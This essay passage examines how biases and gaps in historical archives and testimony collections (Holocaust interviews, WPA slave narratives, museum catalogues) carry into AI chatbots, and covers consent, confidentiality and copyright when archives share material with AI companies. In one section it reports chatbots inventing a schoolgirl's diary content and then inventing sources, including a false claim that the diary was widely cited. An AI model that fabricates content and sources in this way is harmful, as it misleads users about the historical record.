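The SS killed most Auschwitz deportees on arrival, so nearly all testimony about life in the camp comes from the minority it registered as prisoners. If a user asks what happened to the deportees, passages from interviews will describe barracks, roll calls and forced labour, which most of the deportees never saw.

Collections also leave out people who were never invited to speak. Between 1936 and 1938 the Federal Writers' Project, a US government programme, collected more than 2,300 first-person accounts of slavery. According to the Library of Congress's *The Limitations of the Slave Narrative Collection*, the project reached less than two percent of the formerly enslaved people who were still alive. Most Black Americans over 85 lived in the countryside, but the people interviewed were overwhelmingly from towns and cities, apparently because the writers interviewed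 whoever lived near their offices. The number of interviews ranged from three in Kansas to nearly 700 in Arkansas. An answer about slavery in general based on the collection will therefore draw heavily on a few states.

Collections also leave people out because of language. Trouillot points out that most Haitians speak only Haitian Creole, but the letters, proclamations and early histories of their revolution are almost all in French. An English-language collection of survivor interviews will lean towards people who emigrated to English-speaking countries. Survivors who stayed in Poland, or settled in Israel or Argentina, may have experienced the war differently.

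The decade in which testimony was recorded partly limits how old the witnesses could have been during the events. The Fortunoff Archive at Yale began in 1979 and the Shoah Foundation in 1994. Someone who was 40 in 1942 would have been 77 when the first opened and 92 when the second did, so people who were parents of teenagers during the war are scarce in both, and most of the testimony comes from their children's generation. The effect is even stronger in the American collection of interviews with formerly enslaved people. More than seventy years had passed since emancipation, and most of the people interviewed had known slavery only as children or adolescents, so few could describe decades of work in the fields.

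### What the interviewers asked

Scholars have long contrasted the Shoah Foundation with Yale's Fortunoff Archive. The foundation's interviewers are supposed to follow a set format, while Yale's let survivors tell their stories in their own way. Earlier evidence for this contrast came from the archives' policies, close readings of selected interviews and one small empirical study. Trainin, Keydar and Pinchevski tested it in *The Shape of Testimony* (2026) on 1,668 English interviews, 1,000 from the foundation and 668 from Yale.

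The researchers divided each transcript into question-and-answer pairs, and also into fifteen equal parts so that they could compare the same stage of long and short interviews. A language model labelled each pair by topic and picked out the most common topics in each part. It also sorted the interviewers' questions into types such as "what", "who" and "when", and labelled those that did not fit "other". The researchers took "other" questions as a sign of a more open style. They also counted the words in questions and answers and measured how long survivors spoke without interruption.

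The results support the contrast, but mostly for the earlier part of the interviews, where the foundation's interviewers asked longer and more frequent questions and relied more on "what", "who" and "when". Yale's survivors gave longer answers over roughly the first eight of the fifteen parts, and their topics began earlier and overlapped. Around the middle, the foundation's survivors began giving the longer answers. By the end, the two collections were much more alike. Interviews in both usually run from childhood through persecution to liberation and life after the war.

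The comparison cannot separate the effect of the two methods from other differences between the collections. The researchers adjusted for length, since the foundation's interviews are 1.7 times as long on average, but the collections also come from different years and very different groups of interviewers. At Yale, Laurel Vlock took part in 136 interviews and Dori Laub in 108, while no one in the foundation's sample conducted more than 22. Some of the apparent effect of Yale's method may therefore come from the habits of a few interviewers.

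A system that answers from both collections could mistake a difference in interview protocol for a difference between survivors. The foundation's interviews usually end with the survivor going through personal photographs, while Yale's rarely do. A model comparing the two sets of transcripts could easily conclude that one group of survivors was more attached to family memories.

To avoid this, the system needs the interviewers' questions as well as the answers, but software often discards the questions. In *Large Language Models for Oral History Understanding*, Cherukuri, Moses and colleagues (2025) processed 1,002 interviews from the digital archive Densho about the incarceration of Japanese Americans during the Second World War, and kept only the narrators' replies. That suited their purpose, which was to sort sentences by subject and emotional tone. But if the questions were missing from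 a collection used to answer historical questions, nobody could tell whether a witness had avoided a subject or the interviewer had never raised it.

### What formerly enslaved people told white interviewers

An interviewer's identity can affect testimony as much as the questions do. Most interviewers for the Federal Writers' Project were white, and they worked in the segregated South, where a Black person could suffer badly for speaking frankly to a white one. Some interviewers came from families that had owned slaves. The Activist History Review (2020) mentions Ben Leitner of South Carolina, who acknowledged that he had known his interviewer, W. W. Dixon, since childhood.

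A smaller number of Black interviewers also took part, which makes a comparison possible. The historian Paul Escott combined the project's interviews with similar ones that Fisk University had collected earlier. As the Library of Congress reports, he found these differences:

| What the formerly enslaved person said | To white interviewers | To Black interviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Rated the food as good | 72% | 46% |
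| Expressed an unfavourable view of the former master | 26% | 39% |

Escott's figures do not come from an experiment, so the two groups of interviewees may have differed in other ways, such as where they lived or which project found them. But word counts in *I ain't tellin' white folks nuthin* (2018) show a similar pattern, with words related to abuse appearing significantly more often when the interviewer was Black. The same paper's attempt to measure the narratives' emotional tone failed, so software that scores an interview as positive or negative is a poor way to look for this bias.

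Susan Hamlin's case avoids the problem of comparing different people, because the project interviewed her twice in Charleston, once with a Black interviewer and once with a white one. History Matters, a teaching website, presents the pair as a stark example of how an interviewer's identity shapes an interview, although both interviewers used a common set of questions. The white interviewer wrote that Hamlin took her for someone from the welfare office, which had given Hamlin aid, and added, "I did not correct this impression". Hamlin was old and depended on such aid, so she had reason to be agreeable. In its commentary, History Matters asks how Hamlin could describe so exactly what a master said and did when he sold a slave if her own master had never sold any.

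Hamlin also appears under the name Hamilton. A system that failed to link the two names could count her as two witnesses, and would then present her contradictions as a disagreement between two people.

Some of what is missing was cut after the interviews. The historian George Rawick compared early versions of Texas interviews with the versions the state office sent to Washington, and found that most of the deleted material did not fit white ideas of proper race relations. NCpedia, an encyclopedia of North Carolina, adds that readers no longer have the interviewers' questions, so it can be hard to tell what a person was replying to.

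People have used the collection in a way these problems should rule out. In 1998, members of the Sons of Confederate Veterans taught a course at a North Carolina community college in which they used the interviews to claim that 70 percent of slaves had been satisfied with their lives. A chatbot that counted favourable remarks in the collection could produce a similar figure, with a citation for every remark.

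Some historians concluded that the interviews were unusable. John Blassingame left them out of *The Slave Community* because he feared they would produce a picture of kindly masters and affectionate slaves. The Library of Congress makes a better case for using them, because without them most of what remains about slavery comes from the people who owned slaves. The bias varies with the subject. Herman Lantz found no evidence that the interviewer's race affected what people reported about family relationships. A good index would therefore record the interviewer's race, where known, and attach a warning about bias to questions about treatment and masters without discrediting what the same person said about her brothers and sisters.

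### Missing records and inherited descriptions

Written records have gaps too, and some are deliberate. The head of the KGB, for example, proposed destroying the Katyn files. A search program returns nothing for a destroyed file, just as it does for an event that never happened. Archivists can often tell that a file is missing because a register still lists it or a series of numbers breaks off. If they create a separate record of the missing file, the system can retrieve that record and show the user that the file once existed.

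When perpetrators' records survive, they reflect the perpetrators' interests and vocabulary. Fressinet's report of July 1802 referred to "the so-called" Sans Souci and described him as a rebel trying to win over plantation workers. A model that summarised the report faithfully would present a colonel in a war against slavery as a rebel with an assumed name. The report is good evidence that Sans Souci attacked a French camp that month. It is also useful evidence of how French officers saw him, provided the model attributes that view to them.

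*Disentangling Algorithmic Bias from Archival Artifacts* (2026), an audit of AI models that used the Metropolitan Museum of Art's records, notes that catalogue fields for marginalised groups are often sparse or not indexed. Older classifications favoured oil painting and monumental sculpture over textiles and domestic objects, and models that process the records reproduce this ranking. The study also found that apparent model bias can come from how the museum compiled its records. Retraining the model would do little in that case, because the gaps have to be filled in the catalogue itself.

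A gap in a work's ownership history can hide a crime. Suppose a catalogue says that a painting belonged to a Jewish collector in Berlin in 1931 and that a museum bought it from a dealer in 1952. Both statements may be true, and if a user asks how the museum got the painting, the catalogue supports the answer "from a dealer in 1952". But a curator would see the 21-year gap, which includes all of Nazi rule, as a reason to suspect theft or a forced sale. The entry should mark the gap explicitly, because a model that receives only the two completed fields is likely to join them into a continuous story.

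Far more material exists only on paper. Jordan Sand gives the example of a diary by the schoolgirl Setsuko. Many Japanese pupils kept diaries as homework during the war, but Sand explains that publishers have seldom reprinted them. Diaries by soldiers and other adults are easier to find, and some are available in English.

In Sand's test, that imbalance changed what Setsuko appeared to think. According to Gemini, her diary moved from "pride and duty" to "profound disillusionment", and she watched American ships fill the horizon. The real entry ends with a patriotic vow. Sand calls this a lowest common denominator problem, in which chatbots rely on the most popular sources and less common voices disappear. When he asked for sources, the two chatbots that had invented a diary produced more inventions. ChatGPT's response also called this privately printed diary "one of the most frequently cited".

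*Critical Confabulation* (2025) cites earlier research showing that digital collections under-represent Black history. *A Survey of OCR Evaluation Methods and Metrics* (2026) describes how poverty and political persecution affected which Black newspapers survived. The standard tests for text-recognition software include few of these newspapers, so the surviving copies are more likely to enter a collection with transcription errors.

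### Training data as an archive

Waddington argues that a model's training data is an archive. The people who decided what was worth recording, which languages to digitise and which institutions to trust were overwhelmingly Western and English-speaking. In June 2025 she asked four leading models to explain effective forest management. All four left out Indigenous practices, which mainstream environmental research documents extensively. In March 2026 she asked a newer model the same question, and it left them out too.

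When Waddington asked about the gap, the models immediately supplied the missing material. In Trouillot's terms, the facts had been recorded in sources and assembled into training data, but were left out at retrieval. That kind of silence is relatively easy to fix if the user knows what to ask for. Follow-up questions cannot recover the history of a village that no one ever wrote about.

Training data can fairly be compared to an archive, but its gaps are harder to find. An archive usually has a catalogue, a record of where each collection came from, and staff who can explain what is missing. Most AI companies don't publish comparable information about their models' training data.

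In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a chatbot trained on an unusually narrow archive, consisting only of English books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law from before 1931. They chose the cutoff because works up to that date are out of copyright in the United States, and they chose English because it is their own language and they needed to check the texts. They want to study how such a model reasons about inventions and events that its training texts don't cover. They also present it as a way to simulate a conversation with someone from the past.

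In *The Archive is Not a Toy*, Polay, Farr and Jack (2026) object mainly to that second use. The corpus contains what publishers printed, so it leaves out handwritten sources and other languages, and most of its writers were probably white, well-off men. When asked whether it would let a Black professor teach its child, talkie answered no and defended segregation. It also described women as intellectually inferior to men. The critics argue that a casual user will take such replies for what people in 1930 thought, when they reflect what a narrow group of people published. Chloë Farr raised the issue of gaps with two of the developers five months before the release, and says they treated it as outside their scope.

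The developers declined to train the bigotry out of the model because this would put their "thumb on the scale". A version of 1930 without racism would indeed be false, and more comforting than the truth. But the critics answer that the choice of texts had already biased the model, and this seems right. Black newspapers were in print in 1930 and did not defend segregation. A chatbot that answers in a single voice, as "an LM from 1930", merges them with everyone else and mostly reproduces the majority's views.

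The critics ask the developers to release the training data and to design future models with archivists and historians. These steps would let outsiders check the gaps but would not close them. Polay and colleagues themselves say that the handwritten and multilingual sources needed for anything like a full archive of the past do not exist in machine-readable form. Levine and colleagues list adding more languages as a high priority. They also have trouble knowing what is in the corpus they already have. For example, talkie can name laws that Franklin Roosevelt signed as president from 1933, because later texts got past the filter.

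### A coverage audit

A custodian can measure some omissions by comparing the people in a collection with the people the history is about. The estimate of the second group has to come from outside the collection, for example from census research or deportation lists, because a group missing from the testimonies will also be missing from any count based on them.

Take an invented region where 60% of the victims of a massacre were villagers and 40% were townspeople. The archive has 1,000 testimonies, of which 200 come from villagers and 800 from townspeople. To correct the proportions, divide each group's share of the victims by its share of the testimonies:

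| Group | Share of victims | Share of testimonies | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villagers | 60% | 20% | 60 ÷ 20 = 3 |
| Townspeople | 40% | 80% | 40 ÷ 80 = 0.5 |

Each villager's testimony now counts three times and each townsperson's counts half. Suppose that 100 of the villagers and 80 of the townspeople say neighbours helped the killers.

- Unweighted: (100 + 80) ÷ 1,000 = 18%
- Weighted: (3 × 100 + 0.5 × 80) ÷ 1,000 = 34%

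The difference is large enough to change the answer to a historical question. An unweighted count makes the neighbours' help seem fairly unusual, even though half of the villagers who testified reported it.

Weighting makes the result less precise. When a minority of the testimonies counts for most of the result, a few unusual villagers can shift it a long way. To estimate the loss of precision, statisticians divide the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of the squared weights. Here that is 1,000² ÷ (200 × 3² + 800 × 0.5²) = 500, so the weighted collection is about as informative as 500 testimonies in the right proportions.

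Weighting also cannot recover accounts that nobody recorded. Suppose half of the murdered villagers came from places where no one survived. They make up 30% of all victims and 0% of the testimonies, so their weight would be 30 divided by zero, which is undefined. The table doesn't show this because it puts all villagers in one row, so survivors from other villages represent them. This can bias the estimate if the villages differed. Perhaps nobody survived in those places because the neighbours helped the killers more, in which case even 34% is too low, and nothing in the collection can show it.

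Weights also apply to counts, but a chatbot usually writes from a handful of passages. If townspeople and villagers match a question equally well, and the search returns five passages from five different people, there is about a 33% chance (0.8⁵) that none comes from a villager, even though villagers were the majority of the victims. Any bias in the search software would be in addition to this. The system could reserve some passages for villagers, but with only 200 testimonies it would use the same people's accounts repeatedly. It can always state the imbalance next to the answer, for example "80% of these testimonies come from towns, where 40% of the victims lived".

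Auditors should repeat the comparison for age, sex, language, decade and type of interviewer, and focus most on the rows that contain nobody. Staff then need to find out why each one is empty. If the interviews exist in Yiddish and nobody has translated them, or sit on tapes in a storeroom, money can solve the problem. If no one ever invited the villagers, an interviewer may still reach a few of them. The archive can add physical evidence, outsiders' reports and a plain statement that no resident lived to testify for the places without survivors.

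### When a curated collection is still the better choice

Like the curated collection, the open web is biased, and it had no copy of Setsuko's diary. Defenders of general chatbots can therefore argue that a curated collection only exchanges one set of omissions for another.

People can find out what a collection leaves out because it has a boundary. Staff can count what is inside, compare the count with an outside estimate and publish the result. Nobody can do this for the whole web, whose contents change daily, or for training data that a company keeps secret. But the boundary helps only if the custodian does this audit. An unaudited collection under a famous institution's name may mislead people more than the web does, because they trust it more.

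A collection is also better than a general search when it was built to hold accounts that official records left out. Densho's interviews include details of daily life in the camps that government files rarely contain, and these can be hard to find in a general search because so much has been written about the war. For history that some people deny, a selected and labelled collection keeps a denier's pamphlet from being given the same weight as the evidence.

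An archive is a worse source than an ordinary web search for questions that its makers never meant it to answer or had reasons to avoid. A police archive of interrogation records can show whom the police arrested and what they wanted to know. A web search that turns up a few of the prisoners' memoirs is a better way to learn how the prisoners lived and what they believed, and a system that has only the police files should tell the user to look elsewhere.

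## Getting permission from custodians, witnesses and communities

An archive may have judged its sources carefully and measured what they leave out, and still not be free to give them to a chatbot. Suppose that a woman who survived the war in hiding gave a videotaped interview in 1995 and named the neighbour who had informed on her family. An AI company now asks the archive for the interview, and the director agrees. That settles less than it seems to, because other people also have a claim on the recording. The company may need four kinds of permission:

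- Copyright is the right to control copying of the recording and its wording. The archive often owns it, but the woman, the interviewer or their heirs may have kept a share.
- The custodian's terms of use are a contract with anyone who uses the collection. They can forbid things that copyright law allows, though they bind only people who have agreed to them.
- The witness's consent covers the uses she accepted when she gave the interview. It can't cover the neighbour, whom nobody asked.
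- A community, such as a First Nation in Canada, may claim authority over knowledge about its members or ceremonies, whoever owns the tape.

Having one of these permissions does not mean having the others. The US National Park Service's *Copyright and Privacy Restrictions form* requires researchers to get written permission to publish from the copyright holder and from anyone whose name, image, recorded words or private information would appear.

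### What custodians' terms allow

The USC Shoah Foundation revised the terms for the Visual History Archive, its online collection of interviews, in February 2026. The foundation gives each user a limited licence for personal, educational and non-commercial use, and can revoke that licence at any time. Users may not download or republish material or prepare derivative works from it. Anything beyond fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission, needs the foundation's written consent, which it can refuse for any reason.

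These terms clearly allow someone to watch an interview to learn about a grandparent's town, but they don't allow a company to index thousands of interviews, because indexing requires copies and the company's use isn't personal. Under American copyright law, translations and abridgements are derivative works, so a machine translation of an interview would also need permission, though a one-sentence paraphrase probably would not. The company could still argue that its copying is fair use, but it would then be relying on a court's judgement rather than the foundation's agreement.

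The same recording can come with different terms depending on how someone gets it. People who get copies from the USC Shoah Foundation may put them on their own websites if they notify the foundation in advance, display a copyright notice and give credit. They may not combine an interview with falsehoods that could harm anyone's reputation. On IWitness, an educational site, USC licenses some derivative works under similar conditions. At Rutgers University, which provides access to the archive, the notice to users says that the foundation also owns the metadata. A developer who takes only the index terms may therefore still need permission.

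The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's terms of May 2025 forbid anyone to use its content to "train, fine-tune, or otherwise develop" AI models or systems without written consent. This clearly covers training, but it is less clear whether it covers retrieval. Copying the museum's encyclopedia into an index for a chatbot arguably counts as developing an AI system, but having a chatbot open one public page to answer one question probably doesn't.

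The terms on the museum's site also require users to credit the museum by its full name, link to its website where possible, and not imply that it endorses them. A system that retrieves a page can meet all these conditions, but a model answering from training alone usually can't. The museum doesn't own everything it shows. Donors have restricted some items, and the museum leaves users to find out whether anyone else holds rights. A licence from the museum would not remove those restrictions, so a developer would have to record them in each item's metadata.

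Access to Yale's Fortunoff Archive is more restricted. According to a SUNY Empire library guide, users must create an account and request individual testimonies because the content is sensitive. In a guide to papers connected with the testimonies, the archive warns that permission to view its materials does not include permission to publish or cite them. A public chatbot that quotes a testimony and links to it is both publishing and citing it.

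MyHeritage, a commercial genealogy company, has gone further than the museum. The Legal Genealogist, a blog on law and family history, quotes new MyHeritage terms that forbid using AI agents and bots to access or collect data from the company's site, which rules out live retrieval as well as training. The blog stresses that this is contract law, so a website can impose such a rule even on records that are out of copyright. But the contract doesn't bind a company that found the same record somewhere else.

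### What witnesses agreed to

Most survivors who gave interviews in the 1980s and 1990s signed a release, often a very broad one. The sample *Copyright Release* from Indiana University's Center for Documentary Research and Practice transfers all of the interviewee's rights in the recordings to the university, though it also describes the gift as "for scholarly and educational use". The Shoah Foundation states that it obtained all the rights it needed from interviewees, interviewers and camera operators. If so, copyright law probably doesn't require it to ask anyone again before indexing the interviews.

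It is harder to decide what the witnesses thought they were agreeing to. In 1995 a survivor could imagine a student watching her testimony in a viewing room, a historian quoting it in a book or a documentary using an excerpt. Her consent probably extends to software that finds the minute in which she mentions a town, because the archive's catalogue was always meant to do roughly the same thing. But the need to watch the tape also gave an unwritten protection to people she named, such as a neighbour. Once the archive makes every spoken name searchable, the neighbour's grandchildren may find the name in seconds, and so may people who want to harass them.

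Paraphrase is less like cataloguing. Historians have always paraphrased testimony, and survivors who spoke to an archive must have expected it. But a historian signs the work and has normally read or watched the whole interview, while a chatbot may have received only two minutes of it. The terms for an oral history collection at Stony Brook University offer a useful rule, which is that researchers may reuse the data but may not alter the narrators' stories. A short, attributed paraphrase with a link to the recording can comply with that rule. If the system misrepresents what a witness said, it has altered her story, whatever its operator intended.

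Consent given for an old interview is weakest when a system speaks as the witness. The Shoah Foundation wanted visitors to be able to ask survivors questions, so for *Dimensions in Testimony* it recorded several dozen survivors giving new answers instead of relying on its old interviews, according to Lee and colleagues. These survivors knew how the system would use their words. A company that trained a talking avatar on a 1995 interview could not claim that the witness knew this, even with a valid release.

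An archive can ask a living witness for permission again, but time is short for Holocaust survivors. Andrew Dean, writing in Lee and colleagues, cites a 2025 estimate of 221,000 living survivors with a median age of 87, nearly all of whom were children during the persecution. Hardly anyone who was already an adult in 1942 is left to ask. Heirs may own the copyright, but they can only guess whether the witness would have agreed. European data protection law offers limited help because the General Data Protection Regulation covers only living people, although EU member states may add their own rules for the dead.

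### The Belfast Project

Many of the people who speak or appear in interviews about more recent conflicts are still alive, and a breach of confidentiality can put them in prison. From the early 2000s until 2006, researchers working for Boston College interviewed former members of the Irish Republican Army (IRA) and loyalist paramilitary groups about the conflict in Northern Ireland. The interviews, known as the Belfast Project, were to remain confidential until the speaker's death. Courthouse News' *Britain Inches Closer Toward Confidential IRA Interviews* quotes the promise as guaranteeing confidentiality only "to the extent that American law allows".

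In 2011 the US Justice Department subpoenaed the college on behalf of the British government, under a treaty on criminal investigations. It wanted evidence about Jean McConville, a mother of ten whom the IRA abducted and killed in 1972 because it suspected her of informing. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, an American legal organisation, reports that the college handed over the interviews of one participant who had died and went to court over the rest. Two of the project's researchers also tried to stop the subpoenas, but lost in the US Court of Appeals for the First Circuit (*In the Matter of Dolours Price*, 2012). The following year the same court narrowed the order to 11 interviews because the others had nothing to do with McConville, according to the Reporters Committee.

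Police in Northern Ireland arrested Ivor Bell, a former IRA leader, in connection with the murder in 2014. A court acquitted him in 2019, after the judge refused to admit the recordings because they were unreliable. By then Boston College had ended the project and offered living participants their interviews back.

One of the subpoenas asked for anything about McConville's abduction or death in any of the project's other interviews. The trial judge had to review the material in private to find the interviews that qualified. With a search index from the college, that might have taken minutes. An index makes a confidential collection easier for the police to use, and a copy on an AI company's servers gives them a second organisation to subpoena, perhaps in another country. The company may also have logs showing who asked about whom.

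Archivists can't promise witnesses more than the courts will enforce, and should state that limit plainly on the consent form. They should also keep an embargoed interview out of every index and AI service until the embargo ends. Instructing a model not to reveal the interview isn't enough, because a court could still demand the text or an attacker could extract it.

### Fontaine and the default of destruction

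Canada's Supreme Court gave more weight to a promise of confidentiality. For more than a century, the Canadian government and churches ran residential schools that separated Indigenous children from their families, and many of the staff abused them. Under a settlement approved in 2006, former students could claim compensation for serious physical or sexual abuse at private hearings. About 38,000 people made claims, describing the abuse they had suffered and often naming other students as well as the abusers.

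A dispute followed over the records. The government argued that the documents it held were government records, subject to archives and access-to-information laws. The National Centre for Truth and Reconciliation, which holds the main archive on the schools, wanted to preserve them as evidence of what had happened. The official in charge of the hearings wanted them destroyed, because the claimants had been told their evidence would be confidential.

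In *Canada (Attorney General) v. Fontaine* (2017), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld an order that let each claimant choose, over a period of 15 years, to have their records sent to the national centre or to keep a copy. The order set 19 September 2027 as the date for destroying the records of everyone who had not asked for preservation. The judges recognised that some claimants had died without having the choice, and that some of them would have wanted their accounts preserved. They thought that destroying those accounts was a lesser wrong than revealing what most claimants had expected to stay private.

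The files destroyed under the ruling would have been strong evidence against people in Canada who deny or minimise what happened in the schools. The court was interpreting one settlement, so its decision does not set a general rule for archives. But every custodian of old testimony has to decide what to assume about people who never replied, and in *Fontaine* the court treated silence as a refusal. European copyright law makes the opposite assumption for commercial text mining, where developers may generally copy works they can lawfully access unless the owner objects.

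Whether to treat a witness's silence as permission should depend on what the witness was told. A survivor who testified on camera so that the world would know has given some reason to treat silence as permission, but a claimant who described a rape at a closed hearing has not.

### The authority of a community

The order in *Fontaine* treats each record as belonging to one person's story. Indigenous scholars and organisations have argued that some information also belongs to a people. In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance, which take their name from four requirements:

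- Collective benefit: Indigenous peoples should gain from the use of their data.
- Authority to control: they should have the power to govern it, including data that others hold.
- Responsibility: those who work with the data should show how they are using it to support the people concerned, and help them build the skills to use it themselves.
- Ethics: people's rights and wellbeing should guide decisions at every stage, including later reuse.

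The principles respond to an earlier set called FAIR, under which research data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. FAIR concentrates on making data easy to share, and is much less useful to a community that did not want to share the data, or whose children an official counted and described without permission.

An anthropologist's 1920 film of a ceremony, for example, is old enough to be out of copyright in the United States. The museum that holds it may be willing to release it, and the singer may have agreed to be filmed. Under CARE, the museum should still ask the community, which might say that only initiated adults may hear the song, or that outsiders may hear it but a machine may not imitate it. Software can enforce such rules. Mukurtu, an archive platform that began as a project with the Warumungu community in central Australia, lets communities decide who may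 see each item. An AI system has to apply the same rules before retrieval, so that a restricted passage never reaches a model that is answering someone without access.

CARE is not a law, and it is hard to apply. Communities disagree internally, and an archivist has to work out who can speak for them. The principles also assume a people with some form of self-government, so they do not easily fit Holocaust survivors, who came from many countries and have no common authority. Extending the principles too far would also be dangerous. If any group could withdraw records about itself, a town whose residents had helped with a massacre could ask an archive to hide the evidence. A community's claim to control records is strongest where outsiders collected them under colonial rule and wronged that community.

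### How the law separates training from retrieval

Training and retrieval both involve copying, but they affect a text's owner differently. A model that answers from training alone seldom reproduces any one text, but when it retrieves a text and answers from that, people may read the answer instead of visiting the source.

The EU's highest court is now considering this difference in *Like Company v Google*, its first case on generative AI. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, complains that Google's Gemini used its articles without permission. One article reported that a singer wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. When a user asked for a summary, Gemini described a 25-metre pool and critics' objections. Neither was in the article, according to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026).

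On 3 November 2026, Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General at the Court of Justice of the European Union, advised the judges on how to decide the case. According to the court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he considers the questions about training hypothetical because nothing shows that Google trained Gemini on these articles. He adds that training on protected works is generally lawful under the EU's exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of text.

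Under Szpunar's test for retrieval, a chatbot can infringe the publisher's rights if it reached the article unlawfully, for instance by getting around a paywall, or if its answer reuses the article's form of expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original. Anyone may still repeat the facts in the article. The provider is responsible if such copying is inherent in its business model or if it has not taken credible measures to prevent it. According to Rijo, Szpunar also rejects Google's argument that publishers who put articles on the open web have silently agreed to this use. Szpunar still thinks the dolphin summary probably doesn't infringe.

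His opinion does not bind the judges, and Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* lists the case as still under deliberation. The case concerns a special right for press publishers, not ordinary copyright. That right lasts two years and does not apply to anything published before June 2019, so it would not help a library with newspapers from 1943. An archive would have to rely on copyright in its interviews or on the separate EU right in databases. The judges' view of when a chatbot's answer counts as a copy could still influence a case brought on either basis.

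If courts follow Szpunar's reasoning in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), an archive that requires a login will be in a stronger position than one that puts everything on open pages and forbids copying in its terms. But neither archive will own the facts. A chatbot could report in its own words, from the 1995 interview, that the neighbour informed on the family, and this would not infringe anyone's copyright. Copyright is therefore a poor way to protect a witness. Szpunar also warns that intellectual property law can deal with only a small part of what AI will change.

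The United States has no equivalent exception for text mining, and courts decide such cases under fair use, which depends mainly on the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training a model on lawfully bought books was fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated books was not. Two days later another judge in the same court ruled for Meta in a similar case, mainly because the writers had presented too little evidence of harm to their sales.

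Retrieval looks more vulnerable to copyright claims than training, because both legal systems so far tend to be less tolerant of answers that stand in for the source. In a May 2025 report, the US Copyright Office, which advises Congress, concluded that retrieval is less likely to count as fair use when the system summarises or abridges the retrieved works than when it provides links. In November 2025 a federal judge in New York allowed news publishers to continue a lawsuit against the AI company Cohere, partly over summaries that they said replaced their articles. The judge did not decide whether Cohere had infringed. The weaker legal position of retrieval is awkward for archives, because retrieval is the use that can give them credit and a link.

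### Five ways to give access

A custodian with the necessary permissions can still choose how much to hand over. The simplest arrangement is a bulk licence, in which an AI company pays for a copy of the collection. In July 2023 OpenAI licensed part of the text archive of the Associated Press, an American news agency, on undisclosed terms. Such a contract should state separately whether the company may train on the material, because a company can delete files from an index but cannot reliably remove one interview from a trained model. Under a January 2025 agreement with Agence France-Presse, the French news agency, the AI company Mistral may use the agency's articles, back to 1983, to answer questions in its chatbot, but may not train on them. The agency can disconnect the articles when the contract ends.

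Alternatively, the custodian can keep the collection on its own server and let outside software search it. The National Library of Australia does this with Trove, its online collection of newspapers and other material. The software searches Trove with a key that the library issues and can cancel. The library controls which records the software can reach, but not what its operator does with the results. A custodian that wanted to share testimony this way would need a contract forbidding the operator to store the passages or train on them.

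A custodian that runs its own assistant also controls the model's instructions and the wording of its answers. *Dimensions in Testimony* is an extreme example, since its software only selects from answers that survivors recorded. The project required new recordings and, as Lee and colleagues note, extensive human work to train the software to select answers. Few Holocaust organisations could afford that work.

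Open release suits material with little left to protect. The Library of Congress lets anyone download the text of millions of old newspaper pages from its Chronicling America site. In 2025 a group at the Harvard Law School Library released the text of nearly a million out-of-copyright books for AI developers, with funding from Microsoft and OpenAI. Other developers benefited too, because the companies did not buy exclusive access.

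| Arrangement | Control over answers | Cost to the custodian | Power to withdraw material | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk licence | Little beyond the contract | Low, and it may earn a fee | Good for an index if the contract requires deletion; very weak after training | Associated Press and OpenAI |
| Live queries to the custodian's server | Over what the model receives, not what it writes | Moderate and continuing | Strong for future queries, unless the company kept copies | Trove |
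| Custodian's own assistant | Nearly complete | High and continuing | Strong | *Dimensions in Testimony* |
| Open release | None | Low once the material is digitised | Almost none | Chronicling America |
| Refusal | None over answers from other sources | Low, apart from enforcement | Not needed, except for copies already taken | MyHeritage's ban on AI agents |

Live queries are usually the best compromise for testimony by named people, because the archive can remove an interview without asking an AI company to find every copy. Getting the company to agree is difficult. In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (2026), the competition law scholar Thibault Schrepel objects that Szpunar's reasoning assumes publishers can bargain with Google, which no competition authority has established, and asks whether the weaker side has any effective way to refuse. A memorial with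 six employees has even less bargaining power than a newspaper group, so it would do better to negotiate through a consortium or use a standard contract that larger institutions have already secured.

### The case for refusing

Some librarians argue that institutions should be more willing to say no to AI. In a collection by Lee and colleagues, Benjamin Lee takes up the librarian Violet Fox's idea of "AI refusal", which ranges from using no AI at all to rejecting the assumption that AI is inevitable. One reason for refusing is that many witnesses never agreed to have their accounts used in anything like a chatbot, and custodians who hand those accounts over may break the trust that led people to speak. Another is that companies have already taken a great deal of material without asking. Abigail Potter of the Library of Congress complains in the same collection that developers of popular tools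 have taken as much data as they could, including copyrighted work and material from badly underfunded libraries. An archive that supplies more may improve a product it cannot supervise, and its reputation may make the product's mistakes more credible.

Refusal need not apply to every kind of AI. Lee, whose grandmother survived Auschwitz-Birkenau, thinks that text recognition, audio transcription and search pass the test, because without them people could not find much of what the archives hold. He would ask how to use those tools responsibly. According to Ynetnews, Yad Vashem mostly uses AI for this kind of work. An institution can run such tools on its own computers and still refuse to give its material to a public chatbot.

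The main reply is that people will ask chatbots about the Holocaust whether or not archives take part. *Recommendations for Using Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Holocaust Memory* (Walden and Marrison, 2023) summarises workshops that included staff from Yad Vashem and the Shoah Foundation. Participants concluded that if the field did not address the use of its data, companies would gain a monopoly on the most widely available information about this past. They recommended digitising collections in bulk as a matter of urgency and taking an assertive part in training future systems. Some also wondered whether worries about unsupervised users came partly from institutions' old fear of losing their role as gatekeepers. According to The Art Newspaper (2024), UNESCO's 2024 report likewise asked institutions to work with technology companies, but also to explain the sensitivities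 and risks of using the data.

This reply is persuasive only for some material. A chatbot doesn't need a survivor's account of a sexual assault to explain what happened at Auschwitz. Reference works, catalogues and published research already answer most such questions, and a museum can supply those without exposing a witness. If it withholds them too, models will have to rely on worse sources. Refusing to share testimony does more harm for a little-known massacre like the one at Liubar, where a handful of testimonies may be the only detailed evidence and a model without them is likely to use details from somewhere else. There the archive should try hard to get permission from the witnesses or their families. If it can't, it can release a short account of the killings, written by a historian who has read the testimonies, that doesn't identify any of the witnesses.

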